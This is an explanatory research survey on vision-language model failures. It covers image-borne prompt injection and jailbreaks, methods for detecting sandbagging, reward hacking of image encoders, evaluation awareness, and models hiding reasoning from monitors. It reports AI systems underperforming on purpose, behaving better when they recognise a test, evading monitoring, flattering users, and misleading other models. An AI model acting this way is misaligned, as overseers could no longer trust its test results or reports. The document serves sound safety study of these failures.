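More varied training can help in both cases. In a simpler game, agents had to collect apples and could pick up shields to protect themselves from monsters. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained on 25-step games kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step games, which included monster-free periods, behaved almost exactly like those trained on the full 200 steps. Similarly, CLIP needed drawings in its training data to recognise drawings well.

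### Images that carry instructions or jailbreak a model

An attacker can put text in a screenshot that tells an agent to do something its user did not ask for. Unlike a typographic attack, which makes the model misidentify an object, this attack works when the model reads the text correctly. The model's mistake is to treat that text as a command. Removing the text restores good behaviour, but a more accurate encoder would not help and might make the instruction easier to read.

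Training the model's behaviour helps here. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to instructions hidden in third-party content rose from 96.23% to 99.79% alongside adversarial training with an automated attacker. In an external test by the security company Gray Swan, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests covered coding, tool use and computer use, and the published averages do not show how well the defence works against instructions in images.

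Asking a model to describe the picture used in an image jailbreak can help show whether its perception or its policy failed. Describing a forbidden picture as a toy is a perceptual failure, while describing it correctly and still complying is a policy failure. The remedies for the two overlap. In Malik and colleagues' tests, more robust encoders greatly reduced toxic answers under image jailbreaks, probably because they limited how far an attacker could move the vectors that reach the language model.

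Young points out that a jailbreak may succeed because the model learned its safety goals poorly or because it follows them only when it believes someone is watching. When the jailbreak is an optimised pattern of pixels, there is little reason to assume the second, more complicated explanation unless the model also behaves differently when evaluators change only what it believes about monitoring.

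### Deliberate underperformance on a vision test

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is hard to detect because evaluators may not know how well the model could do. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a method that neuropsychologists use to detect people who feign impairment. On a multiple-choice test, someone who cannot tell which answer is right should score at chance, so scoring well below chance requires knowing the right answers.

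On 100 questions with four options each, a model that guesses gets about 25 right. The probability that it gets 10 or fewer right is about 1 in 7,000, so a score of 10 would be strong evidence against random guessing.

With images, however, a model can score below chance without avoiding answers it knows, so a low score is not good evidence of sandbagging unless other causes have been ruled out. PGD can reduce a classifier to 0% accuracy because the attacker uses the right answers to find the perturbations. ResNet-50 scores near zero on ImageNet-A because researchers selected photos that it gets wrong. A misleading background can also push a model repeatedly towards the same wrong answer.

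A model that scores at chance may still be sandbagging. In the pilot experiment for *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), researchers told the language model Llama-3-8B to underperform. It mostly favoured certain positions rather than avoiding the right answers, choosing option E 31.8% of the time and option F 26.1%. An unusual pattern of answer positions may therefore reveal underperformance that accuracy does not. The experiment used text questions, and a larger model might underperform less obviously.

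Another approach is to change the model's incentives. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes a test of whether a model underperforms on ordinary data-analysis questions when it believes that getting more than ten right will lead to the removal of some of its capabilities.

The same method would work especially well for a vision-language model with a separate encoder. In LLaVA, the encoder processes the picture without the question, so the image tokens are the same for any prompt. If accuracy on the same photos fell from 90% to 50% when only the warning changed, the encoder could not be the cause. The evaluator would still need a control prompt with equally long but harmless text, because extra words can themselves lower accuracy.

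Much of the evidence for sandbagging comes from studies that gave the model a reason to do it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) notes that the study that introduced the term told models to give wrong answers to certain questions. In another study, a model with the goal of advancing mathematics learned that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. It performed worse and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. The second study is better evidence of strategy because nobody told the model to fail, but the model's goal still came from the prompt.

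### When training exploits an image encoder

Developers can train an image generator with a reward model that scores each picture, for example by its CLIP similarity to the text "a dog on a beach". Training then reinforces any change that raises the similarity, even if it does not make the picture look more like a dog. The generator might learn to print the word "dog" in the sand, much as fragments of the target sentence appeared in Zhang and colleagues' optimised image.

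The reward model has misperceived the picture, but no outside attacker is involved. Training itself searches for pictures that the encoder scores too highly, as an attacker would. With a more robust encoder, there would be fewer such pictures to find.

Researchers disagree about what to call the generator's behaviour. Shi and colleagues classify exploiting a flawed objective as behavioural for now. *AI Deception* allows some cases to count as deception, where the scoring system receives the false signal. Young considers two possibilities. The system's goal may have become a high score, or it may understand what people want and pursue the score because people judge it by that score. A generator with no representation of its scorer fits only the simpler explanation. If an agent learned of a new scorer and immediately adapted its pictures to it without further training, that would be better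 evidence of strategy.

### Evidence that can separate the explanations

The same wrong answer can also come from a model that barely used the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) discusses the finding that vision-language models often answer questions about images confidently, and often correctly, when they receive no image. In *VTK-Bench* (2026), this reliance on expectations learned from text remained the main cause of false descriptions, even in larger models. A blank-image test is therefore a useful control before attributing an error to the encoder or the model's aims.

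The table shows what one would expect from four simple checks if a single cause were responsible.

| Check | Perturbed image | Unfamiliar image | Guess from text | Deliberate error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the original photo | Answer becomes right | No original to restore | No change | No change |
| Remove the image | Answer may change | Answer may change | Answer stays the same | Depends on the strategy |
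| Read the class from the encoder's output | Usually the wrong class | Often wrong or unclear | Usually the right class | Usually the right class |
| Change only the stated consequences | Little change | Little change | Little change | Answer may change |

None of these checks is decisive alone. A classifier fitted to the encoder's output may find information that the rest of the model cannot use. For example, CLIP's embeddings separated classes of satellite photos better than its text matching did. So when the encoder's output contains the correct information but the model answers wrongly, the model may be using the information poorly or concealing it.

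Shi and colleagues list four ways to gather evidence of strategic deception: varying the incentives, reading the model's written reasoning, checking whether its actions match its stated intentions, and examining its internal values. They expect a strategically deceptive model to represent the truth, what the other person believes, and what the model gains by misleading them. Finding all three would be much stronger evidence of strategic deception than finding the correct class represented in an encoder, but current methods for reading internal values are imperfect.

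Written reasoning is also becoming less dependable as evidence. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When told to underperform, Astra could do so without the monitors detecting it. These results come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, so they are stronger evidence that it can do so than that it tends to.

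### Tests that a model recognises

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. An ordinary image classifier can overfit to a public test set such as ImageNet-C, but it cannot decide to behave better during the test. A vision-language model might recognise a familiar benchmark or an artificial situation and respond differently. Recognising the test would not restore details that a perturbation has hidden from its encoder, but the model could answer more cautiously, mention the visible noise or underperform on purpose.

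Let $r$ be the share of test cases that a model recognises, $q_t$ its rate of misbehaviour in those cases, and $q_d$ its rate in cases it takes for real use. The test then measures

$$r q_t+(1-r)q_d,$$

while the rate that matters after deployment is closer to $q_d$. A fixed test with many cases can give a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) shows how much a model's behaviour can change when it is told it is being tested. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line was added to the prompt identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.2 recognised 40% of the cases in a test as test cases, and took the shortcut in 7% of those and 34% of the rest,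 the measured rate would be about 23% instead of 34%. The experiment used one environment, and peralice calls the results tentative. The added line might also have worked as a hint to behave well.

The GPT-6 Astra system card, from September 2026, shows the same problem in a developer's own safety evidence. OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking problems with an easier but unauthorised target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked that target in 55.4% of cases and Astra in none. Astra may have become more careful, or it may sometimes have recognised the trap. The trade publication Forkast reports that Apollo Research found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of Astra samples at high reasoning effort, but that figure comes from different tests and does not measure how often Astra recognised this one. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits its conclusions and that a zero rate does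 not show that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how a grader or monitor will judge the model, and "oversight gaming" to mean acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. The distinction matters because a model may notice a test and still behave exactly as it would have otherwise, so awareness alone does not make a score wrong.

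*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a similar gap in Anthropic's more recent system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. The card reports that 43% of audit transcripts scored 6 or higher out of 10 for evaluation awareness, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Such a score means that internal readings linked the awareness to a concrete choice by the model. But cheema notes that the card gives little indication of whether these choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

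Measuring a model's awareness of being tested is also difficult. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) treats what models write about being tested as a lower bound, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Classifiers trained on a model's internal activations can detect more, and in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) they could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models examined. But a classifier can rely on differences in topic or format, just as an image model can rely on the background. A better test keeps the task and images identical and changes only the evidence that someone is evaluating the model.

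The vision tests in OpenAI's system card combine text and images in disallowed requests and score whether the response is safe. They measure whether the model follows policy rather than its perceptual robustness, so a model could pass all of them and still mistake a death cap for an oyster mushroom.

### The case for a spectrum

Shi and colleagues see behavioural and strategic deception as two ends of a continuum. A model may flatter users because training rewarded agreement, because it represents agreement as a way to get good ratings, or for a mixture of these reasons. A weak aim could influence an answer without a full plan to deceive. They therefore treat the label "behavioural" or "strategic" as the best-supported explanation of an answer, not a property of the answer itself.

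Distribution shift can contribute to both perceptual failure and strategic misbehaviour. *AI Deception* lists it among the conditions that can trigger deception, since a new situation may reveal an aim that training never corrected. The CoinRun agent is a milder case, because it pursued the wrong goal but did not conceal it.

The continuum describes well how strongly an aim influences an answer, but not how accurately the model perceives an image. A model can misperceive an image with no aim to mislead, mislead someone about an image it perceives correctly, or do both. Shi and colleagues leave adversarial attacks out of their taxonomy, so their argument does not show that a falsified perception is a mild form of strategic deception.

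Both failures can also occur in one incident if an AI agent alters an image to mislead another model. The agent misbehaves strategically, while the other model's output is wrong only because it misperceives the image. A more robust encoder could protect the second model but would not change the agent's aim.
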